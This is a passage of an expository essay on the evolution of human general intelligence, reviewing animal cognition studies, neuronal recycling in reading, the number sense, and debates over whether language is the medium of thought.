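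For the same reason, differences between people may have little to do with the differences between people and chimpanzees. Suppose every human inherited an identical mechanism for learning grammar, and no chimpanzee had it. It could account for much of the gap between the species but would contribute nothing to g, because everyone would have it equally. Conversely, people might differ in some aspect of brain chemistry that has barely changed in six million years. Only comparisons between species can show whether a general capacity sets humans apart.

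### Monkeys, mice and pheasants

Many researchers have nonetheless looked for g within other species, and their results bear on whether only humans have general ability. Burkart and colleagues think the evolution of general intelligence is puzzling, because open-ended learning is less reliable than a specialised mechanism and may need more brain tissue. They conclude that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers, especially those who study primates, still need to show that the statistical factor reflects reasoning and flexibility.

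The clearest results come from mice. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024) reports that in several mouse experiments with five learning tasks, a factor accounted for 38% to 43% of the variation, much like the human figure. The resemblance is partly due to the small number of tasks. In principal component analysis, a common method in animal research, the first component from five completely unrelated tests would still account for at least 20% of the variation. An average correlation of 0.25 is enough to reach 40% with five tests, but fifteen tests would need an average of about 0.36.

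In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, eleven tasks that ranged from reaching around a barrier to telling numbers apart. Every task loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings ran only from 0.25 to 0.54. Leaving out ties, the factor correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better in 64.5% of comparisons. A similar procedure applied to random numbers did that well only about 2% of the time, so the factor is probably real, though weak. Poor measurement may explain some of the weakness, since a monkey may be bored or distracted on the day of testing.

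Whether pheasants showed a general factor depended on the choice of tests. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, raised chicks under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks. They found no significant general factor across all nine, but when they analysed every possible set of six tasks, 14 of the 84 sets produced one. Researchers who used only one of those 14 sets could have concluded that pheasants have g.

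A meta-analysis combines many studies, which partly protects against such accidents. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and found an average of about 0.19. If every test had the same loading on g, that loading would be about 0.43, and g would account for less than a fifth of the variation on a typical test. This is weak support for general intelligence within species, although noisy tests lower the correlations here too.

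Comparisons between species have produced stronger general factors. Banerjee and colleagues report that a factor found in one analysis of 24 groups of primates correctly predicted about 85% of pairwise comparisons. Such analyses combine experiments that different laboratories ran in different ways, so *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) used broadly comparable procedures for all its animals. It analysed results from seven species of apes and monkeys on 17 tasks, which tested self-control, memory, tracking hidden food, and choosing the string or cloth attached to a reward.

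Some species did better overall, and this accounted for 17% of the variation. Another 17% came from some species being better at particular kinds of task. Spider monkeys beat even the great apes at choosing the right string, for example, while orangutans had the best self-control. The remaining 66% was unexplained. Different people had tested different species, which might have created false differences, but strengths at particular kinds of task still accounted for 13% of the variation among three monkey species that the same experimenter had tested.

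Amici and colleagues took their results as support for a mind that is at least partly modular, but the results support a partly general mind equally well. Differences between individual animals accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the models that included them. Whatever makes one primate species better than another at these tasks therefore did not vary much among these individuals.

Burkart and colleagues suggest that general and specialised abilities are also connected during an animal's life. Some skills are fast and automatic because they develop that way, and others because the animal has practised them. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear without thinking, although the skill is learned. The speed and narrowness of an adult's skill are therefore poor evidence that it is innate.

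### Rooks with tools

A correlation between test scores does not show that an animal can do something its ancestors never did. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery found more direct evidence in rooks, members of the crow family that do not seem to use tools in the wild. In *Insightful problem solving and creative tool modification by captive nontool-using rooks* (2009), they gave four captive birds a tube containing a worm on a platform that would collapse if something heavy fell on it. The rooks first learned to nudge in a stone resting at the top of the tube, then began picking up stones and dropping them in. They chose stones small enough to fit a narrow tube, and used one tool to get another. They also bent straight pieces of wire into hooks to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube.

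The last of these is hard even for human children, who do not reliably make such a hook on their own until they are eight or nine, as Laland and Seed point out in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (2021).

Bird and Emery suggested that rooks use a domain-general ability to represent tools. This is plausible, but narrower explanations could also fit the experiments. Rooks build nests from twigs, so handling and bending thin objects may be an ancestral task for them. They had also used ready-made hooks before they made their own. Their flexibility was limited in another puzzle, which required getting food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Rooks that had solved one tube could solve a similar one but not one that looked very different.

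Watching rooks in the wild would probably not have revealed this ability, as with Wallace's captive songbirds. Examining their brains might have given researchers a reason to suspect it, because crows and their relatives have neurons packed about as densely as monkeys do.

### How more can become different

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, make a case for general capacity in which neurons are central. They argue that human minds differ from those of other primates mainly because they can store more information and pass it faster between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They object to theories that credit one special ability, such as grammar or inferring what others think, because no single ability would explain the rest. A gift for grammar, for example, would not explain skill with tools. A theory that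 added a separate gift for each ability would fit the evidence, but this would not support the theory because it could fit any evidence.

Cantlon and Piantadosi make three predictions:

1. Other species should have some success even at tasks that supposedly require a uniquely human ability.
2. Species should differ measurably in basic learning and memory, including on tasks with arbitrary materials.
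3. Small increases in capacity should sometimes produce new kinds of behaviour.

For the first, they can cite many partial successes. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two steps of a puzzle box by watching others, but only children of three and four learned the third. A bonobo that heard English from infancy understood the difference between putting water in the coke and putting coke in the water, but he had trouble with longer requests, such as one to hand over both the peas and the sweet potatoes. In each case, the animal failed when it had more to keep track of. A theory that animals completely lack the ability would have to explain why they succeed at the easier versions.

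Some of the evidence for the second prediction comes from a task that involves picking the odd one out of three objects. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy, chimpanzees 2,208, children aged three to five 203, and six-year-olds 96. In another task, macaques took 400 trials to learn to tell sequences apart, while humans took 30. A mechanism specialised for detecting cheating or for grammar should not help with a task that uses wooden blocks.

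These gaps are enormous, but they reflect more than capacity. A six-year-old has played many games in which an adult wants a particular answer, and can silently say "the different one", while a monkey has to discover that there is a rule at all. Practice can also narrow the gap. After a year of training, chimpanzees roughly matched untrained humans at remembering the positions of five numerals flashed briefly on a screen. With six numerals, the chimpanzees scored 65% and the humans 80%.

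The third prediction matters most here because it is meant to explain how a bigger version of an ape's mind could do things that no ape does. Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest example is the sequence ABAB. A learner that can hold only three items in memory sees ABA, which could be the start of ABAB or ABAC, or a complete pattern that reads the same in both directions. The repetition exists only across four items, so no amount of experience will reveal it to a learner that can't hold four at once. Analogies also require at least four items. To see that a dog is to a wolf as a cat is to a cougar, one has to compare the relation between the first two animals with the relation between the second two.

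They also tested the idea with a computer model that searches for rules that shorten the description of a sequence. For example, "repeat *abb* three times" can replace the nine letters *abbabbabb*. Very short sequences generally have no description shorter than themselves, so even a perfect learner could do no better than memorise them. Rules became useful only when the model could hold more than four or five items, so a small increase in memory changed what it could learn from the same data.

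Computer science has a sharper threshold. To check that a string contains a run of *a*s followed by exactly as many *b*s, a machine has to keep count. If its memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, where *n* is the length of the string, it can recognise only patterns that need no such counting. With more memory, it can recognise a different class of patterns. An animal's memory doesn't grow with the length of the string, so this is more an analogy than an explanation of how apes became human.

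Children are a closer comparison, because their capacity grows with age. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that children start to outperform apes between the ages of three and five, when they become able to handle rules with four elements. The developmental research they cite only partly supports this, since it also puts the explicit use of four-part relations at about eleven. Better evidence comes from children's ability to understand that someone else has a false belief. Among children aged three to five, a general capacity for relating several things at once accounted for 80% of the improvement in this ability with age.

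If they are right, Wallace's surplus is much less mysterious, because any increase in capacity that helped foragers would also have let them grasp longer and more abstract patterns. Larger brains do seem to help animals cope with the unfamiliar. Mammals and birds with large brains for their body size survive better than others in new environments.

### A difference of degree or kind

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli reject this picture in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accept that humans and other animals have much in common, but they argue that only humans can reason about relations independently of how things look. To think that a dog is chasing a cat, one has to represent the chasing and which animal fills which role. People can then recognise the same structure in a creditor pursuing a debtor, even though the two situations look nothing alike. On this view, doubling an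 ape's memory would let it remember more of what it had seen but would not enable it to reason in this way.

Penn and colleagues think many apparent successes have simpler explanations. In a typical test of relations between relations, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. It might do this by noticing how much variety each display contains, without any idea of sameness. Baboons and pigeons have done well with displays of sixteen icons that are either all alike or all different, but they do worse when there are only a few icons. People don't need that many to recognize sameness. Crows have since passed a version of the test, but they could also have done so by comparing how varied the pairs were, so the objection still applies.

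The two sides also disagree about symbols. Chimpanzees do better at matching relations after they have learned one plastic token for "same" and another for "different". Cantlon and Piantadosi think tokens help because the animal can hold one item in mind instead of two shapes and their relation. But the animal may just recall a token for each pair and check whether the tokens match, which requires comparing appearances rather than relations. The bonobo that understood which liquid to pour into which is harder to dismiss. He had to assign the same two liquids to different roles, and he could not have done so just by remembering words or looking at the objects.

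Cantlon and Piantadosi gave their computer model operations such as repeating, pairing and reversing from the start. More memory let the model discover new rules, but only by combining those operations. Cantlon and Piantadosi hold that humans and other primates share the same basic operations, including association, ordering and repetition, while Penn and colleagues believe that apes lack a crucial one. The model does not settle this disagreement because its operations were built in, and nobody can test the question directly by giving an ape a larger memory. Children's memories do grow, but children learn to talk in the same years, so the effects of memory are hard to separate from those of language.

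## Reusing old faculties for new subjects: metaphor, reading and arithmetic

A mind with a bigger memory still needs operations to combine. Cantlon and Piantadosi's computer model produced new rules only by combining operations it already had, and people who meet an unfamiliar subject may similarly combine faculties that evolved for other purposes. Pinker built his answer to Wallace on this idea, arguing that foragers did need a powerful intelligence and that people can apply parts of it to subjects foragers never thought about.

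### The cognitive niche

Except for fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of some other organism that does better if it isn't eaten. Prey therefore evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences, all over many generations. Humans can get round a defence in an afternoon, for example by soaking the toxin out of a plant, and the plant can't evolve a new toxin that fast. Humans do this by working out what causes what, cooperating, and telling one another what they have learned. John Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore called this way of living the cognitive niche.

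In Pinker's account, this kind of reasoning depends on intuitive theories, the untaught understandings of objects, living things or minds that people use to make everyday inferences. Someone who sets a trap has to think about how a weight falls, where the path runs and what the animal will probably notice. The skill takes a long time to learn. Pinker cites figures showing that men in foraging societies eat more calories than they produce until age 18, and that their output peaks at 32.

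This explains why foragers were clever, but a grasp of falling weights is a long way from a grasp of contract law.

### From places to owners

Pinker's second proposal is that people have an ability he calls metaphorical abstraction, which lets them apply faculties for space and force to subjects that involve neither. He starts with ordinary English, which uses the same verbs for both kinds of subject. A messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance goes to Fred, and a traffic light goes from green to red. The wind can force a door open, and Rose can force Sadie, or herself, to leave.

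These expressions matter to Pinker because some inferences carry over along with the words. If A moves from X to Y, then A is now at Y, and it was not at Y before. Now let X and Y be owners instead of places:

| | Change of place | Change of owner |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A canoe moves from the beach to the island | Michael gives Lisa a canoe |
| Afterwards | The canoe is on the island | The canoe is Lisa's |
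| Before | The canoe was not on the island | The canoe was not Lisa's |

Anyone who can follow the middle column can follow the last one without learning a new kind of reasoning. The same reasoning applies to a temperature that rises from 20 to 30 degrees, or to any other variable that changes. The idea of force also carries over. If the wind forced the door open, the door would have stayed shut without it, and if Michael forced Lisa to be polite to Sam, she would not have been polite otherwise. Pinker regards changing values, and the causes that change them, as the basic elements of scientific thinking. People can also combine these elements into larger structures, much as grammar combines phrases.

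Not every inference carries over, as another of Pinker's examples shows. A man who gives away a fish no longer has it, but a man who teaches someone to fish still knows how. Yet English speakers talk about putting ideas into words and getting them across, as if ideas were parcels. Taken literally, this metaphor implies that teachers forget what they teach. Nobody expects this, so people must have some way of telling which inferences to keep. Metaphorical abstraction doesn't explain how they do this, and the problem looks a lot like Fodor's problem of finding the relevant facts among everything a person knows.

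### A mechanism or a manner of speaking?

Perhaps somebody long ago coined these expressions and everyone since has simply memorised them. Pinker offers three kinds of evidence against this.

Children's mistakes suggest that they notice parallels between space and other subjects, such as time. One child said "I putted part of the sleeve blue", and another asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" Adults don't talk like this, so the children weren't repeating memorised phrases. But the parallel they noticed may have been between words, since a child who hears "before" and "after" used of both queues and mealtimes could easily try "behind" as well.

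Pinker also cites experiments in which simple spatial reasoning interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession. This is better evidence because it concerns thinking and not just talking. It would still need a comparison with an equally hard non-spatial task, since any two demanding tasks can compete for attention. Language doesn't seem necessary for the effect. *Metaphors* (2021), a paper on how metaphor evolved, describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys' judgements of space and time interfered with each other. The paper counts this as metaphorical thought. That seems too broad a use of the term, because the monkeys may just have a common system for judging how much there is of anything, and they showed no sign of applying it to a new subject.

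The third kind of evidence is that one event can remind people of another that looks nothing like it. For example, a man whose barber doesn't cut his hair short enough is reminded of his wife, who doesn't cook his steak well enough done. This evidence comes closest to what Pinker needs, because the man has connected hair and steak through a similarity in structure. Penn and colleagues think other animals lack this ability. But these reports are anecdotes, and people can't report useful parallels that never occurred to them.

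The evidence makes it likely that people can match structures across subjects. There is much weaker evidence that trained lawyers and algebraists rely on ideas of space and force when they reason. They might have started with such comparisons and then learned to reason without them.

### Reading on borrowed cortex

Reading is easier to study because researchers can scan people's brains before and after they learn. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so, like written mathematics, it is too recent for natural selection to have adapted brains to it. Yet nearly every reader has a patch of cortex, called the visual word form area, that responds more to written words than to other images. It is on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, in roughly the same place whatever script the person reads.

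The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this with the neuronal recycling hypothesis, in which a cultural skill takes over a circuit that evolved for something similar and is still flexible enough to change. The visual word form area suits reading because it receives fine detail from the centre of gaze, responds to the points where lines meet, and has connections to language areas. In its original form, the hypothesis also implied that the new skill would compete with whatever the circuit did before.

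In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) tested whether reading takes over brain areas used for other tasks and whether those tasks suffer. They scanned 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. The better people read, the more strongly the word area responded to letter strings. Learning in adulthood was enough to produce this effect and nearly all the others. Reading also changed how people processed speech. A region that handles speech sounds responded about twice as strongly in readers as in people who could not read.

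Readers' word areas responded only somewhat less to checkerboards and faces. The difference for faces was clear between the 10 people who could not read and 11 readers from similar backgrounds, but only marginal across the whole sample. In nearby cortex, the strongest responses to faces did not weaken, but reading seemed to stop them from spreading into the surrounding area, mostly in people who had learned to read as children.

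### What did reading push out?

To find out what a particular piece of cortex did before its owner learned to read, which comparing readers with non-readers can't show, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned the same ten French six-year-olds six or seven times, starting before they entered school. At first, the future word area responded weakly to tools and was close to, but separate from, the cortex that responded to faces. It kept its preference for tools even after it began to respond more strongly to words. The researchers revised the hypothesis to propose that a new skill develops in cortex that is only weakly specialised, without displacing established responses.

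Researchers found a larger change when they followed children for longer and showed them pictures of limbs, which the French study had not tested separately. Stanford News (2021) reports that the volume of cortex selective for words doubled during childhood while the volume selective for limbs halved. Marisa Nordt and her colleagues linked the two changes directly. Within eleven years, researchers had reported a small loss of responses to faces, largely stable responses to every older category, and a large loss of responses to limbs. They interpreted all three results as neuronal recycling, so the broad form of the hypothesis is hard to refute.

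A randomized experiment found no sign that learning letters displaced the response to faces. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, gave five-year-olds 30 hours of lessons over two weeks, either in letters or in spoken language. The two courses had different effects on the future word area. But among the children who learned letters, those whose response to words increased most tended to show a larger increase for faces, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. If words and faces were competing for the area, the correlation should have been negative. Two weeks may have been too short for competition to start, since the area did not yet prefer words to other images.

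Recent results are mixed. If words displace face processing from the left hemisphere, people whose responses to words are most concentrated on the left should have the responses to faces most concentrated on the right. Blauch, Plaut and colleagues (2025) found no such relationship in *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*. But *Category specificity in holistic processing* (2026) reports that faces and words interfere with each other when people view them together, while bodies interfere with neither.

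*Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* (Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 children aged 10 to 12 with 20 adults. A limb area on the side of the left hemisphere was about twice as large in the children. In the same part of the brain, adults had more cortex that responded most strongly to made-up words, which looks like recycling. But limb areas also shrink in places where no word area is expanding, including the right hemisphere. Cohnen and colleagues point out that children look at hands more than adults do, and that adults look more at text, so some of the shrinkage may not be caused by word areas taking over the space.

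Reading clearly depends on older circuits, whatever it displaces, but it is harder to say what those circuits contribute. In *The reading brain*, Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) think the circuits' connections matter more than any particular skill at analysing shapes. Even in five-year-olds who can't read, the area that will later respond to words has stronger links to language areas than the neighbouring face area does. The word area also becomes active when blind people read Braille, when deaf people read sign language, and when volunteers learn a script whose letters are pictures of houses. Raised dots, moving hands and houses have hardly any features in common, but readers of all three have to turn patterns into words. Ghuman and colleagues conclude that reading reuses routes that already linked sights to sounds and names, perhaps including the one people use to match lip movements to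 speech. Hardly anyone has tested whether lip-reading and reading use the same cortex.

### Baboons that sort words

If the visual part of reading depends on an older ability to recognise objects, an animal without language might be able to learn it. In *Orthographic Processing in Baboons (Papio papio)*, Grainger, Dufau and colleagues (2012) gave six baboons free access to touch screens. On each trial, a baboon saw four letters, touched one shape for a word or another for a non-word, and received wheat if it was right. Its only clue to which strings were words was that words appeared repeatedly and non-words rarely did.

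In a month and a half, the baboons learned between 81 and 308 words and told them apart from 7,832 non-words with nearly 75% accuracy. They did more than memorise, since even when a word was new to them, they called it a non-word less often than they did actual non-words. They could do this because the researchers had chosen words with common pairs of letters (DONE, LAND) and non-words with rare ones (TELK, VIRT). Like human readers, the baboons also made more mistakes with non-words that resembled words they knew.

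Grainger and colleagues concluded that the baboons had learned which letters go where. *A Visual-Familiarity Account of Evidence for Orthographic Processing in Baboons (Papio papio)* disputes this with simulations in which familiarity with the look of the strings is enough to produce the same results. But *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons* (2014) describes artificial neural networks that learned to represent letters in order from the same strings. Because both mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, the baboons' choices don't show which one they used.

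*Columban Simulation Project 2.0* (2020) describes four pigeons that learned 26 to 58 words by the same method and did about as well as the baboons on new ones. This supports the claim that the skill doesn't require language but weakens the claim that it requires something special about primate vision. A bird's brain is organised very differently from a baboon's, so any animal that is good at learning visual patterns might manage the task.

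None of these animals could read, because the words had no sounds or meanings for them. They had learned only to recognise strings of letters, which is one part of reading.

The animal research also bears on whether anyone could have predicted reading. Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020), in *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, recorded hundreds of neurons in macaques that had never been trained on letters. They concluded that a region monkeys use to recognise objects could have been the starting point for recognising strings of letters. Researchers who already knew that reading was possible could see this potential in the macaques' neurons, but they would not have seen it by watching macaques forage.

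### Rough numbers and exact ones

Arithmetic also has an ancient starting point. Infants, adults and many animals share an approximate number sense, which lets them judge without counting which of two trees has more fruit. Its errors grow in proportion to the numbers. If someone's estimates are typically off by 15%, 10 pieces of fruit will usually seem like 8.5 to 11.5 and 20 like 17 to 23, so the two are easy to tell apart. But 100 will seem like 85 to 115 and 110 like 93.5 to 126.5, so these are hard to tell apart even though they also differ by ten. The difficulty depends on the ratio between the numbers, so 100 and 200 are as easy to compare as 10 and 20.

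This is accurate enough for choosing a tree but far too imprecise for keeping accounts. If the same person estimates 58 and 57 separately and takes the difference, the errors combine, and the answer is 1, give or take about 12. Pinker writes that in most times and places, people's exact numbers have gone no further than "one", "two" and "many". On his account, children get beyond this by noticing that as amounts get larger, positions get further along a line and number words come later in the count. The number sense alone could hardly teach them that "eight" means exactly one more than "seven", because the two amounts feel so similar. They also need the counting routine, which raises the question of whether exact numbers depend on words.

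Schooling adds written procedures that work around the number sense's weakness without removing it. Using the number sense alone, a pupil can estimate that 4,312 + 2,959 is about seven thousand. A pupil who adds in columns gets 11, writes 1 and carries 1, then gets 7, then 12, then 7 with the second carry, for a total of 7,271. In a sum of two numbers, no column can total more than 19. The pupil needs only the hundred sums of two single digits, a rule for carrying, and the ability to keep their place on the page. The method relies mostly on memory, vision and following steps in order, and very little on a sense of quantity.

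The number sense remains useful for checking results, since it lets the pupil see that 72,710 must be wrong. It also affects judgments that don't require it. Adults take slightly longer to pick the larger of 8 and 9 than of 2 and 9, although they know both answers.

### Where the old structure doesn't fit

If people learn new skills by reusing old faculties, they should find those skills easy where the structures match and make characteristic mistakes where they don't. The letters *b* and *d* are an example of a mismatch. According to *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* (2015), people originally process mirror images as equivalent. This works for most objects, because a cup is the same cup whichever side its handle is on, but a child learning to read has to stop doing it with letters.

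Reuse also predicts that some difficulties will occur in pairs. Ghuman and colleagues note that people who have trouble sounding out invented words such as "lerm" often have trouble lip-reading too. Brain diseases that make people mispronounce irregular words such as "yacht" often make it hard to name objects as well. A general problem with speech sounds could explain the first pair without any shared visual route. Electrical stimulation of the word area disrupts reading but not object naming, so at least one part of the system has become specialized for reading.

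Pinker finds similar mistakes in public life. Left to themselves, people run modern institutions with motives that suit families and alliances, which leads to nepotism, cronyism and deference to rank. A university works only if its members share ideas as they would share food and do not accept a theory just because the head of department likes it. Wallace wondered how foragers' descendants could manage governments at all, and part of Pinker's answer is that they do so with difficulty and need many rules.

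People can also shape a new skill to suit an old faculty. Grainger and colleagues suggest that writing systems made of compact symbols in neat rows succeeded partly because primate vision handles them well. To predict reading from the brain alone, someone would therefore have had to guess what kind of script people would invent.

Mathematics offers less room for this kind of adjustment, because schools can choose how to write fractions but not how fractions behave. A child who knows that eight is more than six may well conclude that an eighth is more than a sixth. The counting list, which works so well for whole numbers, doesn't help a child list fractions in order of size, because there is no next fraction after a half.

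## Language: medium of thought, means of combining ideas, or means of sharing them

Darwin and Wright both suspected that language accounted for much of what sets human thought apart. Language lets people correct each other, and a child who thinks an eighth is more than a sixth usually learns otherwise because somebody tells her. People also seem to use language when they think alone. In the early 1990s the psychologist Russell Hurlburt had people wear headphones that bleeped at random moments during the day and note what was going through their minds at each bleep. Apart from people with schizophrenia, everyone reported talking silently to themselves at some of the bleeps, from 7% to 80% of them, and for most people it was more than half. The samples were small, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers points out in *The cognitive functions of language*, and people may report words partly because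 they assume that thoughts come in words. Even if the reports are accurate, people might think in silent speech, or they might use it to comment on thinking that happens some other way.

### Four claims about language

People who say that language makes human thought possible may mean any of four things:

| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | People reason in words and grammar | People who have lost language but still reason well |
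| Joining | People use language to combine the outputs of separate faculties | Animals, toddlers or adults who combine them without language |
| Acquisition | People need language to acquire certain concepts | People who grew up without language but have those concepts |
| Transmission | Language mainly serves to pass on knowledge | Reasoning that fails without language, even in people who already have the knowledge it requires |

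The medium and joining claims are about what happens while someone thinks, whereas the acquisition claim is about how they became able to think the thought. An adult who loses language after a stroke can therefore provide evidence against the first two claims but not the third.

Some versions of the acquisition claim are obviously true. As Carruthers says, nobody would have the concept of an electron without language, because scientists needed many years of shared work to develop it. But this doesn't mean a physicist uses the word "electron" whenever she thinks about one. The claim is more interesting when it concerns something people might have worked out for themselves, such as the difference between seven and eight.

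Carruthers rejects the claim that language is the medium of all thought, but defends the claim that it combines ideas, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke had tested in experiments. In his view, specialised faculties can think without language, but people use sentences for thoughts that combine different subjects. He argues that this is true of humans, and that other minds might combine subjects in other ways.

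The claim that language combines ideas would solve a problem for Cosmides and Tooby, who needed to explain how a set of narrow mechanisms could produce open-ended intelligence. Every language has words for places, colours, numbers and people, and its grammar lets speakers combine them whatever they refer to. The phrase "left of the red truck" combines a direction, a colour and a kind of object. An animal might have a faculty for each of these and still be unable to form the combined thought. If this is right, grammar made human intelligence general by connecting faculties that already existed.

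### A room with one blue wall

Suppose someone hides your keys in a corner of a bare rectangular room, then turns you round with your eyes shut until you have lost your bearings. You remember that the corner had a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right. The diagonally opposite corner fits the same description, so you will choose the right one only half the time. If one of the short walls is blue, you can tell the two corners apart, but only by using both shape and colour.

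Ken Cheng gave rats a similar problem in 1986. Each rat found food in one corner of a rectangular box and started eating. Cheng then took the rat out, disoriented it and put it in an identical box. The rats returned to the correct corner only about half the time, and otherwise mostly went to the one diagonally opposite. They did this even when the correct corner smelled of peppermint and the opposite one of licorice. Rats use such cues in other tasks, so Cheng concluded that they regain their bearings with a module, in Fodor's sense, that takes in only the shape of their surroundings. This would make sense in the wild, because snow and falling leaves change how a place looks much more often than they change its shape.

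Young children seemed to have the same limitation. Hermer and Spelke (1996) and an earlier study by the same researchers tested toddlers in a small room with one blue wall. Toddlers went to the correct corner 31% of the time and the opposite one 49% of the time, while adults chose the correct corner 96% of the time, in results that *Two Fields Are Better Than One* (Twyman, Nardi and Newcombe, 2013) reproduces. Children began to succeed at about six, when many also began to describe the room using "left" and "right". Their use of these words predicted success better than age, vocabulary or non-verbal IQ did.

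In *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) hid a ring of keys in a room about two metres long, with one blue wall, and asked 16 students to find it after turning round at least ten times. In some trials the students also had to repeat a recording of newspaper articles as they heard it. This task, called verbal shadowing, was meant to keep them from forming phrases like "left of the blue wall". The students were very accurate without shadowing, but while shadowing they searched the correct corner and the opposite one at similar rates, as rats and toddlers do.

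Any difficult task might have this effect, so the researchers asked another 16 students to clap along to a changing rhythm. These students did worse than when they had nothing else to do, but better than students who were repeating speech. The researchers also checked whether clapping was easier than repeating speech. People who copied a rhythm while looking for an L among Ts did no better than people who repeated speech, but with only five people in each group, this test could easily have missed a difference.

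Several of the students who repeated speech said that they had noticed the blue wall and tried to use it but couldn't. In another experiment, the researchers hid a sticker directly behind either the blue wall or the white wall opposite, then carried both walls out of the room. Students who were still repeating speech could reliably pick the right wall, which required them to remember only its colour. They seemed to know both the shape of the room and the colour of the wall, but seemed unable to combine the two without language.

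### Chickens, toddlers and failed replications

Other researchers did not find such a large effect. Twyman and colleagues report that in later experiments, verbal shadowing made adults somewhat worse at finding the corner, but so did nonverbal spatial tasks. *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* describes experiments in which shadowing interfered only when the instructions were unclear and there were visual distractions. Repeating nonsense syllables had about the same effect as repeating meaningful prose. This is some evidence against the claim that language combines ideas, because nonsense syllables keep the voice busy but involve no phrases.

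Experiments with animals also seem to contradict the joining claim. Chickens, pigeons, monkeys, fish, mice and ants have all used colours or other features to find their way in similar tasks, without language. Defenders of the claim reply that the animals had a lot of training, often with the reward kept in the same place. Cheng's own rats learned to use features under those conditions. Human adults can do it at the first attempt, so perhaps language lets people combine shape and colour quickly.

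Toddlers are a bigger problem because they need no long training. Children of 18 months use a coloured wall to find the correct corner in a room larger than the one Hermer and Spelke used. Most can't yet say or understand "left" and "right".

Spelke and her colleagues proposed that children do this in two steps. They first use the shape of the room to narrow the search to two corners, then head for the one with the right colour. To test this, the researchers put a red cylinder and two identical blue boxes in a circular room, whose shape gave no clues. Children easily found an object under the cylinder. When the object was in one of the boxes, they chose between the two at random, although they could have used the cylinder to tell them apart. Twyman and colleagues object that the three containers were close together and looked easy to move, so children had good reason not to treat them as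 landmarks.

If the two-step account is correct, it undermines the evidence that language lets people combine different kinds of information. A child who uses shape and then colour can find the right corner without ever thinking "left of the blue wall". Adults might do the same, in which case their success would not show that they had combined the two kinds of information, with or without language.

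In 2010 Judith Bek and colleagues tested the role of language more directly by giving the task to people with global aphasia, which severely impairs both speaking and understanding. These people did no worse than other adults, even though they could no longer have been using language to combine shape and colour. Language may still have helped them acquire the ability, because years of speaking could have permanently changed how they thought about space.

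The philosophical commentary *The spatial reorientation data do not support the thesis* argued in 2002 that these experiments gave no reason to accept Carruthers's view. This verdict was too harsh at the time, because the effect of verbal shadowing was evidence for his view, but later results have made the verdict look about right. In *Author's Response*, his reply to critics, Carruthers maintained that sentences are part of some thoughts and not just a means of expressing them.

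The weaker claim that language helps people combine information has held up better. *Spatial representation across species*, a review that still favours a special system for geometry, argues that humans go beyond this system with the help of language and maps. Children do better at the task if they hear "at the red wall", or even "red can help you". The second hint doesn't give a location, so it probably helps by drawing attention to the wall. Words can evidently help in this way without being the medium in which people combine the information.

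### Thought after language

The claim that language is the medium of thought leads to a bolder prediction, that people who lose language should lose the ability to reason. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that the claim fails because of a double dissociation, in which some people have lost language but can still reason, while others have lost the ability to reason but kept language. If only the first group existed, language might just be more fragile than thought. Finding both groups suggests that the two abilities depend at least partly on different systems.

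The first group consists of people with severe aphasia. Rosemary Varley, a neuroscientist at University College London, studied a man who could neither produce nor understand sentences and had few words left except nouns. He had lost words such as "believe" and "want" but passed tests that required working out what someone else falsely believed. He could also reason about causes, and he still drove and managed his family's finances. Other people with severe aphasia can do arithmetic and algebra.

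Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. The language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to words and sentence structure whether people are listening, reading, signing or speaking. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, hold things in working memory, read computer code or think about other people's thoughts. If people did these tasks in words, the areas that process words should be active.

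For the second group, Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with good language who have difficulty reasoning, including some with brain damage, schizophrenia, or Down or Williams syndrome. Down syndrome is a poor example, because many people with it find grammar particularly hard. This evidence is also less relevant to the claim that language is the medium of thought. It shows that language isn't enough for good reasoning, but someone who thinks entirely in words could still reason badly.

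Not all the evidence from aphasia suggests that language and reasoning are separate. In several studies, people with worse language impairments also did worse on reasoning tests. But strokes often damage neighbouring brain areas together, so these correlations would appear even if language and reasoning were separate. A single patient who still reasons well is more informative, provided that the patient has little language left.

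### Lists, blocks and patterns

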